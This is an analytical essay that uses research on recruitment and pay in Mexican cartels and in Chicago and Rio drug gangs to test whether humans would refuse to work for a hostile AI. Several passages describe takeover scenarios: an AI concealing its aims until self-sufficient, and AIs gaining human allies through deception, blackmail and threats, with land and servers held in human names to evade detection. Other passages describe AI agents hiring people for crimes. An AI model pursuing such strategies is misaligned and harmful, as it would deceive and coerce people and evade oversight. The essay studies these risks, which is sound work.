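# How openly violent criminal organizations recruit and keep workers, and what this implies for a hostile AI that needs human labor

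## The question: would people work for an employer known to be hostile?

Drug cartels, mafias and ransomware groups make their money from crime, and most people who join one know that beforehand. Cartels kill rivals, officials and their own members. Mafias sell protection and punish those who will not pay. Ransomware groups hack into companies and hospitals, lock their files and demand payment to unlock them. Each is an openly violent employer, meaning an organization whose violence or criminality is public knowledge when people join it. They still find workers. Mexican cartels alone have well over 100,000 members by one widely cited estimate, and some mafias have lasted more than a century. Economists, criminologists and police forces have studied what these groups pay, what else their recruits could have done, whom they trick or force, and how they stop people from leaving.

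That record matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers worry that a future AI system might pursue goals at odds with human interests, and might try to take power from people or kill them. At first, such a system would depend on people to keep it running. The research group AI Impacts argues in a post that an AI that killed everyone at once would probably doom itself. People run the power plants that supply its computers. The processors wear out after about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, in which engineers pass on much of the knowledge through apprenticeship.

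An AI system would be self-sufficient if it could maintain its hardware, power and supplies without human workers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about when this will happen. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, even if self-sufficiency also requires that AI systems be able to keep growing in number. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee does not object.

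### The refusal argument

Those tens of millions are a ground for optimism. If an AI turned on people before self-sufficiency, the thought goes, its workers would stop working and the AI would stop with them. Call this the refusal argument. It has four premises:

1. Before self-sufficiency, a hostile AI needs a large number of human workers.
2. Those workers learn that the AI is hostile.
3. Nearly everyone who learns this refuses to work for the AI, whatever it offers.
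4. Neither deception nor force brings in enough workers to make up the loss.

If all four hold, the AI loses its human workers before it can do without them. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason not to attack early, but also a reason to hide its aims until it no longer needed anyone.

Evidence from criminal recruitment can test the claim that people would refuse to work for an AI they knew was hostile. A cartel's recruits already know it is hostile, so each person who joins willingly counts against that claim. Criminal groups also trick and force people into working for them, so their history offers some evidence on whether deception and force can make up for a shortage of willing workers. It offers little evidence on whether people would notice an AI's hostility in time, and none on how many workers the AI would need, which depends mostly on robotics.

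The fewer workers a hostile AI needs, the more widespread refusal must be to stop it. The world has roughly five billion people of working age. If an AI needed 50 million of them, one person in a hundred would have to agree to work for it. If it needed 10,000, one in 500,000 would be enough. Cotra likewise argues that a few coerced people or "willing defectors" matter a great deal once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds.

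The fractions make the AI's position look somewhat better than it is, because workers are not interchangeable. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where someone has to be on site to do the small part of the job that a machine cannot. If the AI needs most of the engineers at one particular chip factory, a surplus of volunteers elsewhere is not much help.

Published versions of the argument that people would refuse to work for a hostile AI are short. Lee comes closest to stating it. Cotra asks him about an intermediate stage in which an AI has all the technical knowledge and directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people. He doubts, without giving a reason, that the humans "would put up with that", and adds that he hopes they wouldn't.

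AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or perfectly persuade everyone with the skills it needs. The post says this might be possible, but would be much harder than winning over a smaller, less scattered group. This supports the fourth premise, though the support is weaker the fewer people the AI needs.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's study of nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change as means of extinction. The team concluded that, to succeed, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and carry on afterwards without human support. The article does not estimate how hard it would be to get human help.

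None of the three states all four premises, and none examines how people behave when a dangerous employer offers them money. The full argument is better treated as a common intuition than as any one author's thesis.

### Karnofsky's case that an AI would find allies

The best-known statement of the opposite view is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published in Cold Takes. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. On his assumptions, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

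The copies would still be vulnerable. Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see that the AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore want property of their own, and human allies would rent servers and buy land for them with money or inventions that the AIs supplied. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities would find the danger hard to detect. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could recruit these allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or through "genuine promises" that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. Threats might also win over political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs.

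This claim is narrower than "people would work for a hostile AI". Karnofsky mostly disputes the premise that workers learn of the hostility. He suggests that even after the AIs hold territory, outsiders might see them gathering resources and acting unethically without being sure how large the threat is. He also disputes the premise that deception and force fall short. Only the genuine promises involve a recruit who knows roughly what the AI intends and helps anyway, and Karnofsky offers no evidence on how many people would accept them. His scenario requires a modest number of well-placed helpers. He doesn't address the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess, or say who would run the power plants in the meantime.

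### AI agents already hire people

AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf with little supervision) now pay strangers to run errands, which was only a thought experiment in 2022. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where agents can hire people for physical tasks. An agent can post a job through a programming interface, and the site holds the payment until the worker finishes. One agent advertised for somebody to meet its user at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

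On February 20, 2026 the site showed 303 listings, which had drawn 50,953 applications. The median price was $25 per worker. About a third of the listings (99) were posted through channels built for software, although a human could have been behind any of them. Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a poster was human, because the site's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that had used a software channel. Mehta and Deshkumar found that some of the jobs were abusive, with money offered for fraudulent accounts, impersonation and scouting locations.

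The market is smaller than its publicity suggests. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026, but a profile is free to create and may never lead to a job. In February, 37 listings were marked "completed", but 35 of them showed no place filled. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited the site again on May 31 and found 779 genuine task listings, more than half of them already cancelled. Only 72 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, under just 20 display names. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

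So there are far more willing workers than jobs, at least for small errands from an unknown employer. This doesn't show whether people would refuse a hostile employer, since these workers have no reason to think theirs is hostile. It is relevant to deception, because they lack the usual signs of whom a job serves. YeckehZaare's audit also found that 31% of the listings asked workers to prove who they were, and an employer who wanted to use force could use a worker's name and face to threaten them.

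*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an AI agent could use such hiring to commit a crime. The agent could split a bank robbery into jobs for different people, so that one rents a van, another drives it to an address and a third teaches someone to pick locks. In another scenario, the user has no criminal plan and tells an agent to make a lot of money. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to run the meetings.

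English law treats a worker who does not know the purpose of the job as an "innocent agent". Krook illustrates this with an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, suspecting nothing, handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. A worker who suspects the truth and avoids asking may still be guilty. But workers who honestly don't know the purpose are protected from prison, which removes one reason people might be wary of odd jobs from strangers.

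### Paid, deceived and coerced labor

An AI or a gang can get people to work for it in three ways. Paid labor is done for money or some other benefit by people who know roughly whom they serve and what the work is for. Deceived labor is done by people who do not know whom they serve or what the work is for. Coerced labor is done under threat or in captivity. These categories can overlap. A courier may suspect what is in a parcel but avoid finding out, and a man who joined a gang for the wages may discover that it kills members who quit.

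For paid labor, economists would start from the recruit's outside option, the best life and income he could have without joining. Under the participation condition, he joins if the pay and other benefits, minus the harm he expects to suffer, exceed that outside option. Suppose a young man's best legal job pays $400 a month and a gang offers $1,000, or $600 more. He joins if he would accept the risk of prison, injury and death for an extra $300 a month, but stays away if he would want an extra $800.

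Deception and force fit the same rule. A deceived recruit underestimates the harm. A threat worsens the outside option from $400 a month to a beating or the death of a relative. "Other benefits" include status, belonging, revenge, and, if the employer is an AI, perhaps personal attachment to it or agreement with its aims.

When a recruit weighs whether to join, only harm that depends on his own choice counts. A cartel will terrorize a town whether or not one more teenager signs up, so the terror gives him no private reason to refuse, and it may make him want the cartel's protection. The argument that people would refuse to work for a hostile AI has the same problem, because a technician may be horrified at the thought of the AI winning and still believe that resigning won't change the outcome. Only conscience, fear of punishment by other people, and doubt that the AI would keep its promises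 would then hold him back. These motives can be strong, but criminal groups have long had to overcome them in their own recruits.

These groups need different kinds of labor, and a hostile AI might need all of them. Cartels and street gangs use many low-skilled people as lookouts, couriers, guards and gunmen, and have to replace the many who die or go to prison. These recruits are the nearest match to Lee's workers with cameras and earpieces. Mafias want a few members they can trust for decades with secrets and property, which is close to what Karnofsky's AIs would want from the people who hold land and servers in their own names. Ransomware groups hire programmers, negotiators and hackers who work remotely and may never learn the real name of the person paying them. An AI hiring skilled staff over the internet would do so in much the same way.

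## How many recruits Mexican cartels need and find

Cartels don't publish lists of their members, and Mexican records rarely show whether a murder victim or prisoner belonged to a cartel. Before 2023 there were only expert guesses at the size of a few well-known groups. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023) instead estimated recruitment from losses in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, published in *Science*. Cartels lose members to killings and arrests every week, yet the violence has grown, so they must be finding replacements. A rough estimate of how many members are killed or imprisoned therefore gives a rough estimate of how many must join. Estimating total membership takes further assumptions, and most of the dispute over the paper is about those.

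### The equation

The model covers 150 cartels that researchers at Mexico's national science council had identified in 2020 from newspapers and blogs about the drug trade. If cartel i has Cᵢ members, and all the cartels together have C, then the size of cartel i changes each week at the rate

dCᵢ/dt = ρCᵢ − η(Cᵢ/C) − θCᵢ Σⱼ CⱼSᵢⱼ − ωCᵢ²

The four terms stand for recruitment, incapacitation, conflict and saturation.

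- Recruitment, ρCᵢ, is proportional to size, so a cartel with twice as many members takes in twice as many recruits. With nothing to hold it back, a cartel would grow exponentially.
- Incapacitation, η(Cᵢ/C), is the loss of members to prison. The state imprisons a fixed number of cartel members each week, about 110 in the whole country, and each cartel bears a share that matches its size. Because the total is fixed, each member's risk of arrest falls as the cartels grow.
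- Conflict multiplies the size of cartel i by the size of each rival j. The weight Sᵢⱼ rises with the number of Mexican states where the two fight and falls with the number of alliances that cartel i has. If every cartel doubled in size, four times as many members would die.
- Saturation, ωCᵢ², covers dropouts and internal quarrels. It is tiny for small groups and keeps large ones from growing forever.

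With a single cartel, the model has no conflict term and can be solved by hand. Suppose the cartel recruits 2.2 people a week for every thousand members, about the rate the paper's estimates imply, and loses 110 members a week to prison. Leaving saturation aside, it breaks even at 50,000 members. A smaller cartel shrinks to nothing because police arrest members faster than it can replace them, while a larger one keeps growing. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues show that no cartel can last if ρ is below 2√(ηω). If ρ is 10% above that threshold, arrests have to rise by more than 21% to destroy the cartel.

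### What the model found

The authors used official yearly counts of homicides, missing persons and imprisonments from 2012 to 2021, smoothed into weekly figures. Between 660 and 1,170 people a week died by homicide or went missing, and between 1,700 and 2,600 went to prison. Most had nothing to do with cartels, so the authors assumed that cartel members made up 10% of the dead and missing and 5% of the people imprisoned. Under those assumptions, cartels lost about 50,000 members to violence and 55,000 to prison over the decade. The authors then searched for the starting size, recruitment rate and other constants that best reproduced these weekly losses.

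In the model's best fit, the cartels grew from about 115,000 members in 2012 to 175,000 in 2022. Raising or lowering the assumed losses by about a fifth gives a 2022 figure between 160,000 and 185,000. The cartels recruited about 13,900 people in 2012 and 19,300 in 2021. In 2021, 6,500 members died in fights with other cartels and 5,700 went to prison. Over the decade, 285,000 people were members at some point, and by 2022, 18% of them were dead and 20% had gone to prison.

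Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that Mexican cartels lost about 12,200 people to killings and prison in 2021, so about 235 recruits a week would have kept their numbers roughly level. The cartels found about 370 a week and grew. The researchers say the cartels would have collapsed without at least 350 to 370 recruits a week, but their own figures imply a lower minimum. Even a shortfall would have taken a long time to hurt the cartels, because the year's losses were about 7% of their membership. The researchers calculate that if nobody had joined after 2022, cartel violence would have taken three years to fall back to its 2012 level.

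The 2023 model also leaves out returns from prison, so its estimate of new recruits includes men who rejoin their cartel on release. The true number of first-time recruits may therefore be somewhat lower than 370 a week.

### Doubling arrests or halving recruitment

The paper's title comes from a comparison of policies. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues ran the model three times from 2022 to 2027, with no change, with twice as many arrests, and with half the recruitment.

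| Scenario | Cartel deaths per week in 2027, compared with 2022 | Cartel members in 2027, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% more | 26% more |
| Arrests doubled | 8% more | 6% more |
| Recruitment halved | 25% fewer | 11% fewer |

"Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico" concludes that more arrests would increase both violence and cartel membership. That is true only in comparison with 2022. Doubling arrests would leave the cartels with about 16% fewer members in 2027, and result in 23% fewer deaths, than keeping arrests at their current rate. That is a large effect for a policy the paper describes as a failure.

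Halving recruitment is also a larger change than doubling arrests. It keeps out more than 9,000 people a year, while doubling arrests removes only about 5,700 more. In this equation, one fewer recruit shrinks a cartel as much as one more prisoner, so halving recruitment does better largely because it affects more people. Raúl Rojas, a mathematician at the University of Nevada, Reno, objects in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* (2023) that a government could do both, and in the model the two together work better than either alone.

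A later model by the same lead author supports some of the pessimism about prison. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (Prieto-Curiel, 2025) models the cartel careers of men born in 1990 and assumes that everyone who leaves prison rejoins. In the model, prison prevents only 9% of the years these men could have spent in a cartel. They are active members for 46% of those years, or 41% if every sentence is doubled. If nobody rejoined after release, the figure would be 36%. Much of this follows from the assumption that everyone rejoins, though the model does reproduce the share of Mexican prisoners who already have a criminal record, about one in four.

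Halving recruitment may be much harder in practice than in the model. In a commentary published alongside the paper in Science, the drug-policy researchers Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) point out that the model treats the recruitment rate, ρ, as fixed, but a cartel that ran short of people could pay more. Americans spent about $150 billion on illegal drugs in 2016. If dealers raised retail prices by 1% and the extra money went to cartel workers, each of the 175,000 would get more than $8,500 extra a year, which is close to Mexico's average output per person. Cartels could also switch to methods that need fewer people, such as sending large loads in shipping containers instead of small ones with couriers.

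Caulkins and colleagues add that they know of no case in which a lack of workers kept criminals out of a highly profitable drug market. They do know of shortages in skilled jobs, such as around 2000, when police shut down some major LSD producers and the trade ran short of chemists who could make the drug in large amounts. A cartel's success in hiring gunmen is therefore weak evidence about whether a hostile AI could hire the engineers it needed.

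### How far to trust the total

Rojas's main criticism concerns the 175,000. Add up the equation for all 150 cartels and leave out saturation, which is very small, and the change in total membership over a year is

ΔC = ρC − η − V

where η is now the number of members imprisoned that year and V the number killed. If membership is stable, recruits must equal η + V. The data therefore give an estimate of ρC, the number of recruits, but they do not give ρ or C separately. A recruitment rate of 1% and a membership of 100,000 produce the same 1,000 recruits as a rate of 2% and a membership of 50,000. Deaths and arrests could even rise for years while the total stayed the same, as long as the cartels recruited faster.

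The 150 equations don't help with this, because in Rojas's view they only divide up a total that comes from elsewhere. They require 22,350 numbers for how fiercely each cartel fights each of the others, which the authors derive from press reports of rivalries and alliances in a single year. They also require a starting size for every cartel, and the authors assumed that the second-largest cartel was half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third of the size, and so on. Rojas notes that the model's own sizes for 2022 no longer follow this pattern, and asks why anyone should believe that it held in 2012.

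Caulkins and colleagues, who admire the project, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. If the true shares of cartel members among the dead and the imprisoned were twice the assumed 10% and 5%, the cartels could be twice as large and the equation would fit equally well. By that reasoning, raising or lowering both shares by a fifth should move the total by a fifth, giving a range of 140,000 to 210,000. The published range is narrower, and they are puzzled that the total does not change in proportion to the shares.

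I find this objection more damaging than the one about the 22,350 numbers, because it also affects the flow of recruits.

The estimated number of recruits depends on which deaths and arrests are counted. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues cite an estimate of 125,000 to 150,000 killings linked to organized crime between 2006 and 2018, or more than 10,000 a year. In their model, between 3,600 and 5,200 cartel members died each year from 2012 to 2018. The two figures are compatible because the victims of organized crime also include shopkeepers, officials and bystanders. But the true share of members among the dead could easily be above 10%, in which case the cartels would need and find more recruits than the model suggests.

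Other doubts concern who counts as a member. Prieto-Curiel told the Los Angeles Times in *How many people work for the Mexican drug cartels?* (2023) that the two shares were an "educated guess", and that the total includes occasional workers, such as peasants who grow opium poppies and gunmen who guard laboratories. The historian Benjamin Smith, who wrote a book on the Mexican drug trade, told the newspaper that the model leaves out the police officers, soldiers and politicians on cartel payrolls. Smith also questioned the use of prison figures, since Mexico jails few of its murderers, but still called the study a "useful exercise".

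The growth over the decade is uncertain too. Caulkins and colleagues ask why cartels would need 50% more people when legal cannabis was shrinking one of their markets and fentanyl was replacing heroin. Americans consume only a few tons of pure fentanyl a year, and making and moving it probably takes fewer workers than heroin. Cartels may have hired people for extortion, kidnapping and illegal mining, or for protection against each other. In the model, having more members leads to more killing, but cartels may also recruit because killing has increased.

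Prieto-Curiel and his co-authors do not seem to have answered Rojas in print. Prieto-Curiel has defended the estimate in interviews, telling The Washington Times (2024) that a cartel population much smaller than 175,000 would have collapsed and a much larger one would have grown too fast. This argument holds only if the recruitment rate is fixed near the model's value. A population of 100,000 that recruited at a higher rate could have survived the same losses, though its members would have faced a higher risk of death. In a 2026 interview with Carin Zissis, *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico*, Prieto-Curiel accepted that data to validate the estimate will never exist. The Mexican government had criticized the study for this lack of data in 2023 and accused the researchers of exaggerating, according to Primicias' *Carteles del narcotráfico 'emplean' hasta 370 personas al mes en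 México*.

### Other estimates

Prieto-Curiel's later figures start from the 2023 results, so they are not an independent check on them. The 2025 study of men born in 1990 estimates that the cartels had 183,000 members in 2025 and recruited about 20,500 people that year. It projects 240,000 members by 2035. The 2023 paper forecast faster growth, to about 220,000 members by 2027.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has published numbers for only the two largest cartels. According to the Mexican outlet Puntualizando, DEA head Anne Milgram told Congress in July 2023 that the Sinaloa cartel had more than 26,000 members, associates, facilitators and brokers worldwide, and the Jalisco New Generation cartel more than 18,800. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then Mexico's president, replied that the United States lacked "good information" (Reuters, *Mexican president refutes DEA estimates of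 cartel strength*, 2023).

The DEA's total of about 45,000 is close to the 46,600 that Prieto-Curiel and colleagues list for the same two cartels, but the DEA counted people in some 100 countries, while the model covers only Mexico. The DEA also put Sinaloa ahead of Jalisco, while the model has about 28,800 members for Jalisco and 17,800 for Sinaloa. A column published by CASEDE, a Mexican research group on security, gives a much higher figure of about 236,000 people for these two cartels inside Mexico. That estimate assumes that every full member has ten hangers-on, as the American Mafia's soldiers once did, a comparison the column describes as unverified.

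Cartel membership could be around 100,000 or well above 200,000, depending on whom one counts. There is better evidence that cartels replace thousands of people a year. They have kept fighting each other through a decade of killings and arrests, which they could not have done without a steady supply of recruits.

### Cartel members as a share of the population

Rojas compares the estimated 175,000 cartel members with the 60 million people who work in Mexico, formally or informally, which gives only about three cartel members per 1,000 workers. The paper's description of the cartels as the country's fifth-largest employer leaves out the public sector, where schools alone employ more than half a million teachers. It also counts 150 organizations as one employer, though many of them are at war with each other.

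The share is larger among young men, the people cartels mainly recruit. Mexico has about 17 million men between 15 and 35, and the cartels' 175,000 members equal about one in 100 of them. That slightly overstates the share of young men in cartels, since many members are older than 35. About one in 900 men in this age group joins each year. The study of the 1990 cohort puts lifetime recruitment at 15,000 to 16,000 of 1.35 million men, or 1.1%. These are national averages, and recruitment varies widely by place. Prieto-Curiel contrasts Acapulco, where members recruit friends, relatives and neighbors, with Mérida, which has almost no cartel presence and so hardly any members to recruit others.

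These numbers can be read as support for the refusal argument, since about 99 in 100 young men do not join. Three in 1,000 of the world's working-age people would be 15 million, which is fewer than the tens of millions in Cotra's guess but far more than enough if an AI needed only thousands.

Cartel membership, which that comparison treats as the number of people willing to join, is closer to the number the cartels have places for. Nobody has counted the men who would accept a cartel's offer. If Caulkins and colleagues are right that drug trafficking has never stalled for lack of ordinary workers, then more people are willing to join than are hired, perhaps many more.

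The opposite error is also possible, because some recruits have no choice. The 2023 model has a single recruitment rate, so it counts a boy who answers a cartel's advertisement on social media the same as a man whom gunmen take from a bus station. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025) gives the two kinds of recruitment separate probabilities. In its model, a person whom the cartel forces joins whatever his alternatives are, and a person who receives an offer follows a version of the participation condition. Homicide and prison records do not show whether a dead man or a prisoner was forced to join, so they do not show how common each kind of recruitment is.

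How strongly the 370 recruits a week count against the refusal argument depends on how many were forced or tricked into joining. Replacing the losses of 2021 took about 235 people a week, or 63% of those who joined. If fewer than about 37% of recruits were forced or tricked, the cartels could have kept their numbers level with willing recruits alone. Above that share, they needed forced or tricked recruits to avoid shrinking.

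## What recruits are paid and what they risk

Researchers have estimated the participation condition, the rule for when a willing recruit joins, for drug gangs in Chicago and Rio de Janeiro. In 2026, Mexican reporters published what appears to be part of a cartel's payroll. Most recruits at the bottom earn only somewhat more than they would in a legal job, and some earn less. Roughly 4% to 10% of members die each year.

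### The participation condition as a formula

Suppose that a gang would pay a recruit w dollars a year. It would also give him benefits in kind worth b, such as meals and transport, and status and company worth s. Joining adds d to his chance of dying that year and p to his chance of going to prison. If V is the value he puts on his own life, K is what a prison term would cost him and u is his outside option, he joins when

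w + b + s − dV − pK > u

V only describes how a person trades money against danger. A man who will take a one-in-100 chance of death for $500, but not for less, behaves as if his life were worth $50,000 to him. Economists estimate V for people in dangerous legal jobs from the extra pay they get for the risk.

Pay, the outside option and the chance of death are the easiest terms to find out. Leaving out the rest and rearranging gives

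V < (w − u) / d

Here w − u is the wage premium, the gang's pay minus the recruit's best legal pay. Anyone who joins either values his life at less than this fraction or gets something the fraction omits. Leaving out prison makes the fraction too high, and leaving out benefits and status makes it too low.

The formula also leaves out conscience. *Living on the Edge* (Carvalho and Soares 2013), an economic study of drug gangs in Rio, includes it. In its model, a young man takes the illegal job if it pays enough more than the legal one to make up for the risks and "the moral conflicts that some may face", and the extra pay needed varies from person to person. In terms of this model, the refusal argument is that nearly everyone's moral objections to working for a hostile AI would outweigh any offer.

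### A Chicago gang's accounts

The economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh obtained a Chicago crack-dealing gang's monthly accounts covering four years, with six months missing. The leader had kept them to run the business and report to his superiors, and a former gang member passed them on. The accounts leave out what the leader earned on the side and what the sellers stole, so Levitt and Venkatesh treat the recorded income as a minimum.

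The gang was one of about 100 in a larger organization that worked much like a franchise. Each local leader paid tribute to the central leadership and kept the remaining profit. The gang had three officers and 25 to 75 foot soldiers, typically aged 16 to 22, who sold the crack on the street. In 1995 dollars, the leader made $4,200 a month in the first year and $10,900 in the fourth, and each officer made roughly $1,000. A foot soldier made $140 a month in the first year and $470 in the fourth, for about 20 hours of work a week. The first-year pay came to $1.70 an hour, or about $2.50 with what he probably stole, both well below the federal minimum wage. Foot soldiers lived with their families because they could not afford their own place, and 40% to 50% of them held a legal job at any given time.

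In the early years, foot soldiers' current pay was too low to meet the participation condition, even without counting the danger. Levitt and Venkatesh explain why they worked anyway by tournament pay, in which people accept low pay at the bottom for a chance at very high pay at the top. The whole organization had about 3,000 foot soldiers, 100 local leaders and 16 central leaders. If a foot soldier's chances matched those proportions, he had about a one-in-30 chance of running a local gang and a one-in-190 chance of reaching the central leadership. One foot soldier told the researchers, "I figure I got a chance to move up."

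Levitt and Venkatesh estimated what that chance was worth by averaging the pay of everyone in the organization, including leaders. With theft and side income, the average was $5.90 an hour in the first year and $11.10 in the fourth, against about $4 after tax in a legal job. Joining therefore paid better than legal work on average, but not in the most likely case, because on those odds more than 95% of foot soldiers would never run a gang. The average also takes no account of members who die while waiting for promotion. Members of this gang lost their chance of promotion when police arrested the leader and other officers. Rivals soon took over its territory, and most of the former members gave up dealing.

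The danger came mainly from wars with neighboring gangs, which took up about a quarter of the period. Before the gang conquered its northern rival's territory in the third year, 1.2% of the core members (the leader, officers and foot soldiers) died in an average month of war, and none died in peaceful months. A core member who stayed for all 42 recorded months had about a one-in-four chance of dying. That is about 8% a year, around 80 times the homicide rate among black American boys aged 14 to 17 at the time. He could also expect at least two injuries, mostly from gunshots, and almost six arrests. The gang was so small that the death rates must be based on only about a dozen deaths.

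Foot soldiers knew the danger and asked to be paid for facing it. Before the conquest, their pay rose from $130 a month in peacetime to $220 in wartime. Levitt and Venkatesh used this rise and three other comparisons to estimate how much members valued their own lives.

| Comparison | Extra pay per month | Extra chance of death per month | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot soldiers' pay in war and in peace, before the conquest | $90 | 1.2% | $7,500 |
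| Foot soldiers' pay after the conquest and before it | $333 | 0.3% | $110,000 |
| Average gang pay and legal pay, before the conquest | $108 | 0.4% | $26,100 |
| Average gang pay and legal pay, after the conquest | about $390 | 0.7% | $54,700 |

The $7,500 estimate is probably too low, because a foot soldier may not have been free to sit out a war, and fighting well could earn him a promotion. The $110,000 estimate is probably too high, because the gang was also becoming more profitable, so part of the raise was not compensation for danger. All four estimates leave out injuries and arrests, and counting those would lower them. Estimates for ordinary American workers usually run to millions of dollars, far above even the highest of the four.

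After the conquest, foot soldiers no longer earned extra in wartime. They made $540 a month in peace and $370 in war. Levitt and Venkatesh suggest that the leader, who lost money during wars, may have run short of cash. Even so, foot soldiers' wartime pay was well above what it had been in the earlier wars.

### Drug gangs in Rio de Janeiro

Carvalho and Soares used a survey of gang members in Rio. In mid-2004 Observatório de Favelas, a Brazilian organization founded by people from the city's poor communities, had ten interviewers with some previous connection to drug gangs interview 230 members in 34 favelas (slums). All but five were male, and their ages ranged from 11 to 24. The interviewers chose people they could reach, so the sample may not be typical.

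The 230 members earned about $300 a month, 23% more than other young men in the favelas. They typically worked more than ten hours a day, with about one day off every two weeks, so their hourly premium was probably smaller, and they may have earned less per hour than the other young men. Two years later 45 of them (20%, or about 10% a year) were dead, including 40 who had been killed. Carvalho and Soares point out that less than 1% of the American military personnel who fought in Vietnam died there.

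The same calculation as in Chicago gives an even lower value for a life. A 23% premium on these wages is about $56 a month, or $670 a year, and dividing that by a 10% yearly chance of death gives roughly $6,500. The true figure is probably higher, because gang members would have earned less in legal jobs than the average young man. They were younger, more often illiterate and more often black, all of which lowered legal wages. But even if a member could have earned only $150 a month elsewhere, the figure would still be below $20,000.

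Promotion was quicker in Rio than in Chicago but brought a smaller raise. The ranks in Rio, from lowest to highest, were lookout and local carrier, street seller and wrapper, soldier, and manager. The average manager was not yet 18 and had been in the gang for less than three years. Managers earned 90% more than entry-level members, while the Chicago leader earned 10 to 20 times as much as a foot soldier. Managers in Rio were also 10 percentage points more likely to die within two years than entry-level members. The prospect of riches at the top therefore explains less of why people join gangs in Rio than in Chicago.

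Pay rose by about 10% with each year in the gang and by about 5% with participation in an armed fight. Members whom the gang had punished for breaking its rules earned 17% less. Schooling made no difference to pay. Each past gunfight was also associated with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of dying over the following two years. If these correlations are causal, a fight raised pay by about $15 a month, or $360 over two years, in return for that extra risk, which implies a value of $18,000 for a life. But reckless members may both fight more and die more for other reasons.

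Education raises pay in legal jobs but not in the gang, so a gang job should appeal most to people with little schooling. Neither source of data could test this alone, because the survey covered only gang members, while the Brazilian census covered all young men in the favelas without recording who was in a gang. Carvalho and Soares combined the two by assuming what share of young men worked for gangs. For example, if that share were 10%, and 12% of gang members and 6% of all young men in the favelas were illiterate, then 20% of the illiterate young men would be in gangs (0.12 × 0.10 / 0.06).

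Nobody knows what share of young men work for gangs, so the estimates assume 5%, 10% or 15%. An earlier estimate of gang employment implies about 6.5%. Depending on the assumed share, illiterate young men were 6 to 20 percentage points more likely to work for a gang, and black young men 6 to 17 points. Young men whose families did not own their homes were also more likely to join.

### The Jalisco cartel's payroll ledgers

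On February 22, 2026, Mexican soldiers fatally wounded Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, the leader of the Jalisco New Generation cartel, near Tapalpa. The next day, journalists entered the house where he is thought to have been hiding, before the authorities had secured it. The newspaper El Universal published handwritten and printed financial accounts that it said came from there. Federal prosecutors said that outsiders had contaminated the scene and that investigators could not determine whether the reported objects were found there, according to Mexico News Daily's *No tape, no guards*. The Financial Times could not verify the documents either, according to its report published in Spanish as *El «narco-libro de cuentas» del jefe del cártel de la droga mexicano* (2026).

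According to Zissis, lookouts earned as little as $140 a week and gunmen about $225, when the minimum wage was about $90. The Financial Times report also gives $225 for gunmen, but $113 for "vigilantes", a Spanish word that could mean lookouts or guards. At the exchange rate of the time, $225 was about 4,000 pesos, or 16,000 pesos for four weeks, which matches the monthly pay for gunmen in El Imparcial's *CJNG pagaba 16 mil pesos al mes a pistoleros* (2026).

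El Imparcial compared that pay with official figures showing that about 134,000 state and municipal police officers earned less than 15,000 pesos a month. Diario de Yucatán's *Policías ganan menos que los sicarios del CJNG* (2026) makes the same comparison. Police work is probably the legal job most like a gunman's, so a young man willing to carry a gun for a living could often earn more from the cartel. However, the cartel pay comes from accounts in one part of Jalisco, while the police figures cover the whole country.

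The wage bill offers a rough check on the weekly rates. La Silla Rota's *“El Mencho’s” Payroll* reports that 63 people guarded and supported Oseguera in Tapalpa for a combined 291,000 pesos a month, but La Silla Rota or its source probably mistook a weekly figure for a monthly one. As a monthly total, it would be only about $260 per person, far too little to fit the other figures. As a weekly total, it would come to about $71,000 a month. That is close to the $70,000 that the Financial Times, citing El Universal, reports for December, which covered 26 gunmen, 30 security guards and other expenses.

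The same accounts show income of almost $500,000 from drugs and slot machines in Tapalpa that December. Before the cost of the drugs, the cartel could have doubled wages and still kept most of this income. Caulkins and colleagues argued that a cartel short of workers could raise pay, and the accounts, if genuine, suggest that this one could afford to do so but didn't need to. Levitt and Venkatesh attributed the low pay of foot soldiers in Chicago partly to a "reserve army" of people waiting to take their places.

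### The price of a lookout's risk

A lookout on $140 a week earns about $7,300 a year. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that legal work and social programs together offer a young man a little less than $5,000, so the wage premium is about $2,300. In the cartel-size model, 6,500 of 175,000 members die in a year, a risk of about 3.7%. Dividing $2,300 by 3.7% gives an implied price of about $60,000 for a life, or 12 years of the legal income.

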